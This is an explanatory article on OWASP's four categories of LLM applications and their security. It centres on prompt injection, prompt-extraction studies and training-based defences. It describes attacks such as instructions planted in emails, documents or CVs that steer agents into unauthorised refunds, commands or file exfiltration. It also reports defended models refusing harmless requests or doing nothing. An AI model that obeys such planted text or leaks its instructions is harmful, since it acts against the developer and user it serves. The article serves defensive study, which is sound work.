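# Architectural categories of LLM applications and their security profiles

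## What LLM applications are made of and the four categories

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows from it. An LLM application is software that calls such a model and uses its output. Examples include customer-service chat windows, search pages that answer in full sentences, and coding assistants that edit and run files. All of these can run on the same model, but the harm an attacker or an accident can do through them differs greatly because their builders connect the model to different things. Some connect it only to a chat window, while others connect it to a mailbox, a customer database or a payment service.

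Security specialists classify LLM applications by design so that a team can tell which risks to look for in the type of application it is building. One classification comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that runs open-source software security projects and whose "Top 10" lists of risks many developers consult. In October 2024, it divided LLM applications into four categories: prompt-centric applications, plug-ins and extensions, agents, and complex systems.

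### One call to a model

A customer might ask the assistant on an online shop's website whether she can return shoes she has worn once. The shop's software puts the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions, before her question and sends both to the model. *Security Steerability is All You Need* (2025) gives typical examples of these instructions, including bans on generating code and on speaking badly of the brand's products. The software usually adds any earlier messages in the conversation too, since the model keeps no memory between calls. Everything the model receives in one call, whoever wrote it, is the context. The model then produces a piece of text, the output, and the call ends.

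Most of what turns an LLM into a product happens outside the model. Trend Micro, a security company, describes a layer of "application services" that handles logins, sessions, logging and connections to other systems, along with prompt templates that combine predefined instructions with live input. The model can't check who a customer is, so if the assistant greets her as Maria, it's because ordinary code checked her password and put her name into the template.

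The context also has no enforced boundary between instructions and data, which sets LLM applications apart from older software. Databases separate commands from values and browsers separate markup from text, and standard web defences rely on those distinctions. A model has no equivalent, as Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* points out. Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, similarly told ReversingLabs that instructions and data share one channel. A user can therefore type something that makes the model depart from the developer's instructions (direct prompt injection), and a stranger can plant such text in a web page or an email that the model reads later (indirect prompt injection).

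The model's output has no effect until a person or a program uses it. *Security Steerability is All You Need* gives the example of a customer-management application in which the model writes both a message and its recipient list. Someone who can steer that output can make the company send phishing mail to its own customers. Another application places the model's text inside a web page, where a corrupted answer could carry a malicious link or script into the reader's browser. In these examples, the mail server and the browser work as designed, and the mistake is in the code that passed the text to them unchecked.

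In Help Net Security's *LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk*, James Wickett, who runs the security company DryRun Security, says the hardest habit to unlearn is thinking of the model as the brain of the application. He says teams should treat it as "untrusted compute" instead. This means the rest of the program checks the model's results before acting on them.

### How a tool call works

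A model only outputs text, so it can't look up an order or send a refund by itself. Developers get around this with tool calls, in which the model outputs a function name and arguments in a structured format and the surrounding software runs the function. For the shop, a tool call would work roughly like this.

1. The shop's software adds to the context a description of each available tool. One of them might be a function that takes an order number and returns the state of that order.
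2. The customer asks where order 4417 has got to, and the software sends the whole context to the model.
3. The model emits a short piece of structured text that names the order function and gives 4417 as its argument.
4. The software reads that text, checks it (or doesn't), and runs the function against the order database with the shop's own credentials.
5. The software adds the result to the context and calls the model again, and this time the model writes an answer for the customer.

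Nothing touched the database until step 4. The model's output may well refer to someone else's order or a function that doesn't exist, and whether that has any effect depends on the checks the developer wrote at that step. If the developer wrote none, the model's text is in effect a command with the shop's full authority.

Step 5 is easier to overlook. The result is added as text to the same context as everything else, so the model reads what anyone wrote in it. For example, an order record may contain a delivery note that a customer typed in three weeks ago.

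*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025), which describes a course on building and attacking such software, shows this with a simple example. Its application uses ReAct, a pattern in which the keywords Thought, Action and Observation mark the stages of the model's work. The model has two tools, one that searches a document store and one that runs commands in a terminal. When a user asks about the Pokémon Bulbasaur, the software fetches a matching document and puts its contents in the Observation field of the prompt. The students then poison a document. Its text enters the model's context in the same way, the model responds with a tool call, and the terminal runs a command that nobody authorised. The instructors made the tool insecure on purpose, so the exercise doesn't show how often such attacks work in practice.

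### Four questions that make up a security profile

An application's security profile is the set of answers to four questions about it.

People other than the developer and the user can often write text that the model reads. For example, if an application reads product reviews, anyone who can post a review can add text to the model's context.

An LLM application's risks depend partly on the data and authority it holds. IBM's *Securing Generative AI Solutions* lists several risks of generative AI, including that a model may produce wrong or undesirable output, disclose private information, or take actions it shouldn't. An application can disclose only data it can reach, and it can take only actions that someone has authorized it to take. Wrong output requires neither data access nor authority, so it is a risk in every design.

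The harm an LLM's output can do depends on where the output can go. Text on one customer's screen can mislead that customer. The same text in a bulk email can mislead thousands, and output passed as an argument to a payment function moves money.

The parts of an LLM application differ in who maintains them. In its technical guidance for developers, the Singapore Government separates a model that an agency deploys and fully controls from one that it rents as a service, and notes that full control can ease privacy concerns. Plug-ins, document stores and software libraries can also be maintained by somebody else, who can change them after the shop has tested them.

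### The four categories

The four categories appeared on October 24, 2024, in OWASP's *LLM and Generative AI Security Solutions Landscape*, a reference guide to security products for people who build or defend LLM applications. A revised edition followed on January 5, 2025. The guide was meant to help organisations choose tools at a time when, according to a line from the 2025 edition quoted by Aqua Security, the flood of new products had added to the confusion over where to spend security budgets. Categories made for that purpose can be useful even if they aren't based on measurements of which designs attackers actually break.

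The *Analyst Report* from Mindgard, a security vendor listed in the guide, describes each category and its main risks in one line. The report is a paraphrase and is not always careful. For example, it lists model theft as LLM06:2025 in OWASP's Top 10, but the 2025 edition had removed model theft from the list, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The one-line descriptions are best used as a starting point, and they need more detail.

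The guide calls prompt-centric applications "static prompt augmentation applications". The developer writes a fixed prompt in advance (static), and the software adds it to whatever the user types (augmentation). The application then only returns the model's text to the user. Mindgard names prompt injection and data leakage as the risks.

The terms "plug-in" and "extension" cover connections in two opposite directions. Mindgard describes third-party tools that build an LLM into existing software; a writing aid inside a word processor would be one example. The U.S. Census Bureau, in training slides on LLM vulnerabilities, describes extensions that the model calls while responding to a user, which is the same as a tool call. In both senses, a plug-in is a component that connects a model to other software, either by giving the model a tool or by putting a model inside an existing program. The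 stated risks are weak interfaces between programs, unauthorised access to data and compatibility faults. The Census Bureau's slides add that software invokes these plug-ins automatically and often chains them together, which leaves "little application control over their execution".

An agent also uses tools, but the model decides the order of the steps. In a simple plug-in application, the developer writes the sequence in advance, such as one lookup and one reply, whereas an agent's model chooses the next action in a loop, receives the result, and continues until its own output marks the task as finished. OWASP, in a paper on agentic AI, lists planning and reasoning first among an agent's typical elements, and defines them as formulating, tracking and updating a plan of action. Mindgard rightly says that agents need strict measures to prevent unauthorised actions, but doesn't explain how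 to list the permitted actions of a program whose steps were not written in advance.

Mindgard describes complex applications as advanced applications that need several layers of security controls to prevent misconfigurations, data breaches and compliance problems. This is nearly circular, because it states what the category requires and not what belongs in it. A more usable definition is an application that combines several models, agents, data stores and services under shared orchestration, meaning that a central program or agent hands out the work and collects the results. Slides by Sotiropoulos, hosted by the US standards agency NIST, show how systems grow into this shape. They begin with one model that has tools. Then a central agent distributes tasks to sub-agents. Finally, the agents reach third-party tools and agents across the internet through standard protocols such as the Model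 Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a service describe its tools to a model and receive tool calls.

Other sortings cut the field elsewhere; Cisco's *AI security reference architectures*, for instance, separates chatbots, applications that retrieve documents, and agents.

### What became of the categories at OWASP

Parts of the division are older than the 2024 guide. OWASP (2023) had already addressed its Top 10 to people building "applications and plug-ins". Later developments give less reason to expect the four categories to become a standard.

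In November 2025 the project published OWASP's *Solutions Reference Guide Q2_Q3’25* (2025). Its official summary covers a lifecycle from planning and data handling to deployment and monitoring, frameworks for agentic systems, and methods for red teaming (attacking a system to test it). The four categories don't appear there or in the summary of OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For LLM and Gen AI Apps Q2 2026* (2026), which maps products by lifecycle stage. Summaries leave out most of a guide's contents, so this is weak evidence that OWASP abandoned the categories, but it suggests that OWASP no longer organises the work around them.

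OWASP's online directory, the *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, supports the same conclusion. It tags products by lifecycle stage and, for most of them, by the risks they address. An open-source vulnerability scanner from Garak is listed under "Test & Evaluate" with the 2023 number for prompt injection, while a gateway from the networking company F5 is listed under "Operate" with four risk numbers. Neither entry has a tag for application category. A team that knows it is building a plug-in would still have to work out for itself which of these products it needs.

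In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for one of the four categories, agentic applications. It includes risks such as goal hijacking and rogue agents that, according to Real Python, have no equivalent in a single exchange with a model. OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Initiative* now publishes separate product landscapes for LLM and generative applications, agentic AI, and red teaming.

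Agent risks have also moved up the general OWASP list for LLM applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Excessive agency means giving an application more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, and Real Python connects its rise to the growing number of tools that applications give models. The U.S. Census Bureau's slides, which draw on an earlier edition, treat insecure plug-ins as a separate vulnerability, but the 2026 list has no such heading.

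### One shop, four designs

The online shop can build its assistant in any of the four ways.

In the prompt-centric design, a developer writes the return policy, delivery times and opening hours into the system prompt, and the model answers customers' questions in a chat window. It has no access to orders, so a customer whose parcel has gone missing gets the general rule about missing parcels and a phone number.

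In the plug-in design, the assistant can look up orders through a plug-in that another company supplies and hosts. The shop has given the plug-in a key to the order system. When a customer asks about an order, the model emits a tool call, the plug-in returns the order's status along with everything else in the record, and the model turns this into a sentence. The developer has fixed the sequence at one lookup and one reply.

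The agent handles the shop's support mailbox without an employee starting it on each message. When a customer emails about a lamp that arrived broken, the model's successive outputs might lead the agent to open the order, compare the date with the return policy, issue a refund through the payment service, send an apology and go on to the next email. Other messages might need fewer or more steps.

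In the complex system, one agent sorts incoming messages, another handles refunds and a third writes to couriers and suppliers, while an orchestrating program passes work between them. Before the model answers, the software fetches relevant passages from a store of policies, product manuals and old support tickets and adds them to the context. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). All the agents log in to the shop's systems with the same credentials, because that was the quickest way to set them up.

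The four questions give a different answer for each design:

| Design | Who can write text the model reads | Data and authority | Where output can go | Who maintains the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | The developer; the customer in the chat | The contents of the system prompt; no power to act | The customer's screen | The shop; the model's supplier |
| Order plug-in | Also the plug-in's maker, and anyone whose words sit in an order record | Read access to orders | The customer's screen; the plug-in company's servers | Also the plug-in's maker |
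| Email and refund agent | Anyone who can send the shop an email | The mailbox, the orders and the power to refund | Outgoing email; the payment service | The shop; the model's supplier; the mail and payment providers |
| Complex system | Email senders; authors of anything in the document store; agents whose output feeds other agents | Everything the shared credentials open | Other agents; couriers and suppliers; the payment service | Several teams and outside companies |

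The rows are simpler than a real shop's setup would be. The refund agent would very likely reach the payment service through a third-party plug-in, in which case the plug-in's maker also belongs in the agent's row.

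## Prompt injection, the weakness all four categories share

All four of the online shop's designs let outsiders write text that the model reads, and prompt injection exploits this. An attacker puts an instruction into text that the model is supposed to treat as a question or as data, and the model follows the instruction.

### How data comes to work as an instruction

Suppose a customer emails the refund agent about a broken lamp and adds a sentence asking the model for a refund larger than the lamp's price. That sentence passes through the application as follows.

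1. The software fetches the email and adds it to the context as a tool result. It puts role tags, which are short markers, around the email to label it as outside content.
2. The software turns the whole context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have a number. The system prompt, the email and the role tags all end up in one sequence.
3. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. Every earlier token can influence the calculation, and no part of it looks up who wrote a token and excludes the ones without authority.
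4. If the customer's sentence shifts the probabilities far enough, the model outputs a tool call for the larger refund. As with any tool call, the software runs it unless its own code checks the amount.

The role tags are the model's only formal sign of where the email came from. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes such labels as conventions, not architectural separation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts that people first got models to answer questions by typing "User:" and "Assistant:" in front of lines of text. Model providers later replaced those words with tags that only software can insert. This stops users from forging the tags, but the tags themselves enforce nothing. The model has to learn from training examples that text inside tool tags should inform its answer and not direct it.

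Ye and colleagues tested how well models learn this. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to name the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only pick up the effect of the tags. They then put text written in the style of a user's request inside tool tags. The style outweighed the tag across four open models, with the classifier giving "user" a probability of 76% to 88% and "tool" never more than 20%.

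The misreading also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a private file to an outsider, the success rate rose from 2% in the group where the injected command registered least as user text to 70% in the group where it registered most. The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may distinguish the roles better. The classifier detects only a linear signal, but its success in predicting attacks suggests that it measures something real.

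### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The user is the attacker in a direct injection and often the victim in an indirect one. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce content that its provider trained it to refuse, such as instructions for violence.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections break different rules, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by the parties involved. A jailbreak involves a provider and an untrusted user. A prompt injection also involves an application developer, whose instructions the attack violates. For example, if an application scores job applicants' CVs from 1 to 10, an applicant can hide a line in the CV that tells the model to print 10. Printing a number is harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop this attack.

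Researchers disagree on the boundary between jailbreaking and prompt injection. Serpa and colleagues count jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers build injections, say the two overlap but neither contains the other. Tricking a translation tool into writing code, for example, is an injection but not a jailbreak. A harmful request to a model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak, but it isn't an injection because there are no developer instructions to override. Damianakis and Psounis's view is more useful to application developers because it makes clear that the model's supplier can't train against violations of rules that only the developer knows.

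### A formal definition

In the simplest formal account, the application gives the model an original task and the attacker supplies a different one. Serpa and colleagues say that the injection succeeds if the model completes the attacker's task instead of the original. This definition is too narrow for agents, which can do both. The refund agent, for example, might answer the lamp email politely and correctly while also paying out too much. Chen and colleagues' *StruQ* covers this case by counting an attack as successful if the response obeys the hidden instruction, whether or not the model also completes its original task.

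Damianakis and Psounis write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data, including retrieved documents and tool results. The attacker inserts a text x into u for a direct injection or into d for an indirect one. The model then produces a response R, and a judge decides whether R achieves the attacker's objective O in violation of the application's policy or the user's intent. The attacker looks for the x that makes this most likely:

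highest value over all x of Pr[ R achieves O, given C with x inserted ]

The definition uses a probability because the same context can produce different outputs on different runs. It also takes the highest probability over every possible text, which makes testing difficult. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^250 texts that are 50 tokens long. A test with a fixed list of attacks covers a tiny part of that space, so its result is only a lower bound on what the best attack could do.

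Damianakis and Psounis argue that the space has structure all the same. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts injections by what the attacker manipulates to get the model to comply. It has six classes:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how legible it is to inspection
- the reason it gives for complying
- the situation it describes
- the form of response it asks for

The lamp email could belong to several of these classes at once, depending on its wording. To compare the taxonomy with real attacks, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into one of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled thousands of them. Most attacks combined several techniques from only a few of the classes. Widely used agent benchmarks tested only part of the taxonomy, and attackers in one competition that let them adapt favoured the classes those benchmarks cover least. The six classes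 are a hypothesis about how models turn context into behaviour, and Damianakis and Psounis expect to revise them as new attacks appear.

### From a trick on chatbots to an attack on other people

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) traces direct injection to work by Perez and Ribeiro in 2022 and indirect injection to Greshake and colleagues in 2023. In direct injection, a user who talks a translation service into doing something else mostly misuses a service that was already open to them. In indirect injection, the instruction can sit in a web page or an email, so the attacker needs no account with the application and can attack the person using it.

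Commercial products proved vulnerable almost immediately. Serpa and colleagues describe a 2023 study called HouYi, in which researchers attacked 36 commercial AI applications and succeeded against 31. Ten vendors confirmed the flaws. Planted instructions have since appeared on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and a measurement by Google in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Injections are still on only a tiny share of pages, but an attacker targeting one application only needs to plant text where that application will read it.

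### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a flaw security engineers already knew. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. If a website carelessly pastes a visitor's input into a command, a visitor who types SQL into the surname field can change what the command does. SQL injection belongs to a family of flaws in which commands and data share a channel, and *StruQ* traces that family back to payphones. A 2600 Hz tone on the voice line signalled to the exchange that the caller had hung up, and people discovered that they could get free calls by playing the same note on a toy whistle from a cereal box. The phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel.

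Databases have an equally thorough fix in the parameterised query, also called a prepared statement. The program sends the command with placeholders and sends their values separately, so the database engine never treats the values as commands, whatever they contain.

In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Many people had expected it to be fixed as SQL injection was, and the NCSC itself had suggested that it might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). Parameterised queries work because a database engine handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far.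 Developers can train it or mark up its input so that it behaves as if it distinguished instructions from data, but the underlying mechanism has no such distinction.

He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who lacks that authority. The refund agent fits because it is allowed to issue refunds and the customer isn't. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whom it is acting for. If a model can always be confused, developers have to make attacks less likely to succeed and limit the damage when they do. According to the article, an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of an LLM.

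It also warns against filters that block known attack phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. In *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity*, Alam, Islam and colleagues (2026) built a gateway that labels each part of a prompt by its source and then searches the less trusted parts for forbidden patterns. It intercepted all 100 attacks in their own test set and none of the 50 harmless requests. They caution that the set is small and lacks variety. They also measured only what the gateway stopped, not how a model behaved. An attacker who avoids the listed patterns would be a much harder test.

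### Attempts to build the missing separation

Some researchers have tried to build the separation between prompt and data that the NCSC says doesn't exist in LLMs. *StruQ* models its design on the prepared statement and gives the LLM one input for the prompt and another for the data, but only one of the design's two parts behaves like a prepared statement.

The first part is ordinary code. It joins the prompt and the data with delimiters made from reserved tokens, after deleting anything in the data that would produce those tokens, so an attacker can't forge the exact boundary. But the model still receives a single sequence, so the second part has to teach it what the boundary means. Chen and colleagues took a standard set of training examples and left half of them unchanged. In the other half, they added an instruction from another example to the data portion, if there was one. The correct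 answer was always the answer to the real prompt, so the model learned to ignore instructions after the boundary.

*StruQ* tested two models of about 7 billion parameters by planting an instruction to print a particular word. Handwritten attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time against undefended models, and its defence cut this to 2% or less while barely changing scores for general usefulness. Computer-optimised attacks were much harder to stop. The strongest kind uses the model's internal gradients to search for effective text, and its success rate fell from 97% to 58% on one model and from 99% to 56% on the other. Most attackers don't have access to a model's gradients, but the defence is still weaker than a prepared statement in SQL, which an attacker can't defeat by searching for a better input.

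Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced this failure to the training objective. *StruQ* rewards the right answer but never shows the model the wrong one. Since an LLM can produce an enormous number of different outputs, making one of them more likely does little to make a particular bad one less likely. *SecAlign* gives the model both. Each training example has an input with an injection in it, a good answer to the real instruction and a bad answer to the injected one. Training then minimises

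loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad)) ] )

Here P is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training responds to the difference. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Comparing both probabilities with the original model's discourages training from changing the model more than necessary.

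Without a defence, optimised attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The rates fell to 27% and 45% with *StruQ*, and to 1% and 8% with *SecAlign*. General usefulness didn't fall, but a follow-up with a larger model found a serious drawback.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that the method had taught models to ignore whatever instruction came last, because the training injections always came at the end of the data. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request. One 70-billion-parameter model completed 59.8% of a benchmark's office tasks before this kind of training and 15.5% after it. In one case, a user asked the model to read a notice from the landlord and adjust a rent payment, and it returned nothing. The model's attack success rate on that benchmark was 0%, but this result is less impressive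 because the model often did nothing.

The remedy was to put about half of the training injections at the beginning of the data and to use the model's own earlier answers as training targets. The model then completed 84.5% of the tasks, and its attack success rate was 1.9%, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. A low attack success rate doesn't show whether a model can still do its tasks, so developers should check both.

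OpenAI has taken a more general approach, training models to rank instructions by source. Wallace and colleagues ranked the system prompt highest, then the user's messages, then tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it agrees with the higher-ranked ones, so a car-sales bot should speak Spanish on request but shouldn't sell a car for one dollar. For conflicts, they mostly trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated any instruction in a web page as a conflict. They report that defence against system prompt extraction improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks, which they had left out of training, by more than 30%. The model also sometimes refused harmless requests.

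*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trains the same behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and a grader scores them. A second model attacks the one in training and revises its attacks after each failure. A short program, rather than another language model, checks whether each response kept to the higher-ranked instruction. On GPT-5-Mini, the average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, but more than one attempt in ten still succeeded. The trained model did slightly worse on measures of chat quality.

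*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels, and *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) generates good and bad answers by running small programs. However, ranking by source has a limit that more training examples won't remove. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that existing methods fix the list of roles during training. If an agent loads one file of instructions from its own developer and another from a stranger, and both arrive under the same role, the ranking can't separate them.

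Ye and colleagues, citing work from 2025, write that when attackers adapt to the defence they face, their success rates routinely approach 100%, even against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

These attempts don't refute the NCSC's argument. *StruQ*'s filter gives the same kind of guarantee as a prepared statement, but the guarantee covers only the delimiters, not the model's behavior. How the model responds to the filtered input is a learned tendency, which training can strengthen a great deal without turning it into a rule. The improvements are still useful, and how useful depends on what the application can do.

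### A simple estimate of expected loss

A developer can make a rough estimate with three numbers:

expected loss = attacker-written texts that reach the model × chance that the model follows one × loss then reachable

Suppose 1,000 such texts reach the shop's prompt-centric chatbot in a year and the model follows 1% of them. Each success produces a silly or misleading answer that costs the shop 1 euro on average, so the expected loss is 10 euros. The refund agent uses the same model, so each attack still has a 1% chance of success. Only 100 attackers email it, but each success costs 500 euros, so the expected loss is 500 euros.

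All the figures in this table are assumptions, including those for two changes the shop could make to the agent. The last column assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Design | Texts | Chance per text | Loss per success | Expected loss | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1,000 | 1% | €1 | €10 | Over 99.9% |
| Refund agent | 100 | 1% | €500 | €500 | 63% |
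| Refund agent, better-trained model | 100 | 0.1% | €500 | €50 | 10% |
| Refund agent, refunds capped at €20 | 100 | 1% | €20 | €20 | 63% |

The model has the same weakness in the chatbot and the agent. An attacker is almost certain to fool the chatbot at some point and is less likely to fool the agent, but the agent's expected loss is fifty times as large. In this example, a cap written in ordinary code reduces the agent's expected loss more than a tenfold improvement in the model would, although the cap doesn't change how often the agent is fooled.

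The NCSC recommends estimating the loss by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the application's tools. The loss is easy to estimate when the application can issue refunds up to a set limit, and much harder when it can access a mailbox of customers' private messages.

The three numbers also affect one another. A refund agent that pays out 500 euros attracts more attackers than a chatbot does, and those attackers have a reason to keep rewording their emails until one works. The number of texts and the chance per text would both rise after the first success, so a developer who measures them in a month with few attacks will probably underestimate the loss.

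## Prompt-centric applications

The estimate above put the shop's loss from prompt injection at only 10 euros a year because it assumed that a successful attack on the chatbot produced nothing worse than a silly answer. It left out other ways to lose money. Even without tools, a chatbot can disclose its instructions, run up a large bill, or send a script to an employee's browser. It can also promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer, even without an attacker.

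### One request from template to screen

Suppose a customer asks whether she can return shoes she has worn once. The shop's software handles her question in five steps, each of which can go wrong.

1. The software loads the system prompt, which a developer wrote some time ago. If the shop has since cut its return period from 30 days to 14, the model will be working from the old rule.
2. The software inserts the customer's question and the earlier messages in the conversation. She may have typed an instruction instead of a question, or pasted in a 200-page document. A bug at this step could also insert another customer's messages.
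3. The software sends everything to the model's supplier, which charges for each token going in and coming out. The model may return a correct answer, a false one, an essay on an unrelated subject or a copy of the system prompt.
4. Ordinary code processes the answer. It might shorten the text, check its format and save it. If the code pastes the answer into a database command, the database may execute part of it.
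5. The browser displays the answer. If the page inserts it as HTML, the browser will run any script it contains. The customer may also believe the answer and act on it.

### What system prompts contain

In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) examined 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. They merged four public collections in June and July 2026 and counted 370 distinct documents after grouping near-duplicates. Anthropic had published 31 of the 407. Outsiders extracted or reconstructed the rest, so nobody outside the vendors can confirm that they match what the products run.

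A simple program sorted each paragraph into one of eight types by its vocabulary. It assigned 58% of the words to tools and protocols, 12% to formatting and 5% to safety policy. Only 0.2% dealt explicitly with the boundary between instructions and untrusted text. Among lines with emphatic words such as NEVER or CRITICAL, 639 were about using tools and 56 were about harmful content. Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a system prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of values.

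The percentages are rough. In a trial on 48 paragraphs, the program chose the right type for 35 (73%), and it did slightly worse on both tools and safety. Still, the gap between 58% and 5% is large enough that it would remain even if the program had sorted many paragraphs wrongly. The collection also includes coding agents and other products with many tools, so a shop assistant's fixed prompt would have far fewer words about tools.

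Patsakis and colleagues could compare a published prompt with a leaked one for five Anthropic models. On average, 76% of the published text's five-word sequences also appeared in the leaked file, which was more than six times as long. This suggests that the leaks are fairly faithful, at least for Anthropic.

System prompts also need maintenance. Of the 407 files, 286 contain both language asking for short answers and language asking for thorough ones. The method used to find this language can't show whether the two requests conflict, since one might apply to greetings and the other to research questions. But a developer who adds a rule after every complaint could easily end up with conflicting instructions, as well as dates and web addresses that nobody remembers to update.

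Thirty-five of the 62 vendors had at least one defence against prompt injection in their prompts. Most of those vendors relied only on telling the model not to disclose its instructions.

### How often applications and models disclose their prompts

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested how well that instruction works in live products. They chose 200 applications from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They sent every application a set of extraction attempts that security communities had published, repeating each attempt ten times. They counted a leak if the developer confirmed it. When they couldn't reach the developer, they required at least seven of the ten answers to agree and two researchers to accept the case independently.

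Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked their prompts, and the leak rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. About 52% of the leaked prompts included an instruction to keep the prompt secret. The instruction failed in at least about 80% of the applications that used it. This minimum assumes that all 136 prompts that didn't leak, which can't be checked, also included the instruction, so that about 553 of 689 applications with it leaked.

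Yang and colleagues trace the failure to what they call attention drift. As the model starts its answer, the user's request gains influence over the next token and the defensive instruction loses it. They tested seven existing defences and found that extra wording in the prompt kept the applications useful but gave limited protection, while stronger methods made them less useful. Their own method adds a short sequence of trained vectors after the defensive instruction to restore its influence. It protected prompts about as well as the strongest alternatives and kept the applications over 33% more usable. Training the vectors requires access to the model's weights, so a shop that rents its model would depend on the supplier to train them.

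Serpa and colleagues tested models directly, rather than applications, in a game they call Nevan. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, which a researcher steered for part of the campaign, then tried to get the code. The researchers took the models from the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many suppliers' models. They removed duplicates and froze the list on October 6, 2026, which left 363 models to test.

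The agent got the code from 296 of the 346 models that could take part (86%) and failed with the other 50. Another 17 couldn't take part, for example because they produced only audio. The agent also got the code from four models that came out after the freeze. At least 272 of the 300 successes took a single message.

The 50 models that did not reveal the code include many of the newest from the largest developers, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. They withstood many attempts, and in one late stage of the campaign, roughly 2,700 conversations produced only one more code. A shop that picks a recent model from one of these developers probably gets better protection against casual attempts. Updates may not preserve that protection, since GPT-5 did not reveal the code but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did.

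In Nevan, Serpa and colleagues used only one attacking agent and stopped attacking a model after its first leak, so the results don't rank techniques or show how often each model would leak. They counted only exact copies of the code, so a model could have revealed half of it and still passed. The code also had no stated purpose, so the game doesn't test whether a model would protect it more carefully if it were labelled as a password.

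*Just Ask* (2026), a paper on extracting system prompts from leading models, concludes that prompt secrecy is "not achievable with current technology". That may be slightly too strong, since 50 models resisted extraction. But developers can avoid relying on secrecy by writing prompts that do no damage if they leak.

### Why secrets and access rules don't belong in a prompt

The harm from a leak depends on what the developer put in the prompt. Every leaked prompt that Yang and colleagues examined revealed how the application worked, which helps a competitor copy it. A smaller number revealed something worse:

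- 5.1% described internal workflows, such as the names of tools and their parameters
- 4.7% contained material from the application's private documents
- 2.9% contained the developer's personal details, in some cases a home address
- 1.6% contained access secrets, such as keys to other services

One popular travel planner had its key for a mapping service in the prompt. Anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

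Patsakis and colleagues found no such keys. A scanner flagged four of their 407 prompts, all false alarms. At a rate of 1.6%, 370 distinct prompts should contain about six secrets. The scanner may have missed some, and Yang and colleagues used a broader definition of a secret that includes private web addresses. Another plausible explanation is that the collections mostly cover established software vendors, while anyone can publish an application on a platform like the GPT Store.

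OWASP's guidance, which Serpa and colleagues quote, is that a system prompt shouldn't be "considered a secret" or "used as a security control". Putting access rules in the prompt is a common example of the second mistake. Suppose the shop puts its trade prices in the prompt and tells the model to give them only to trade customers. A visitor can then get the prices by claiming to run a shoe store, because the model can't check.

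The shop should instead check the visitor's login in ordinary code and add the trade prices to the context only if she has a trade account. The model then can't disclose them to other visitors, however persuasive they are. In general, the software shouldn't send the model anything the user isn't allowed to read.

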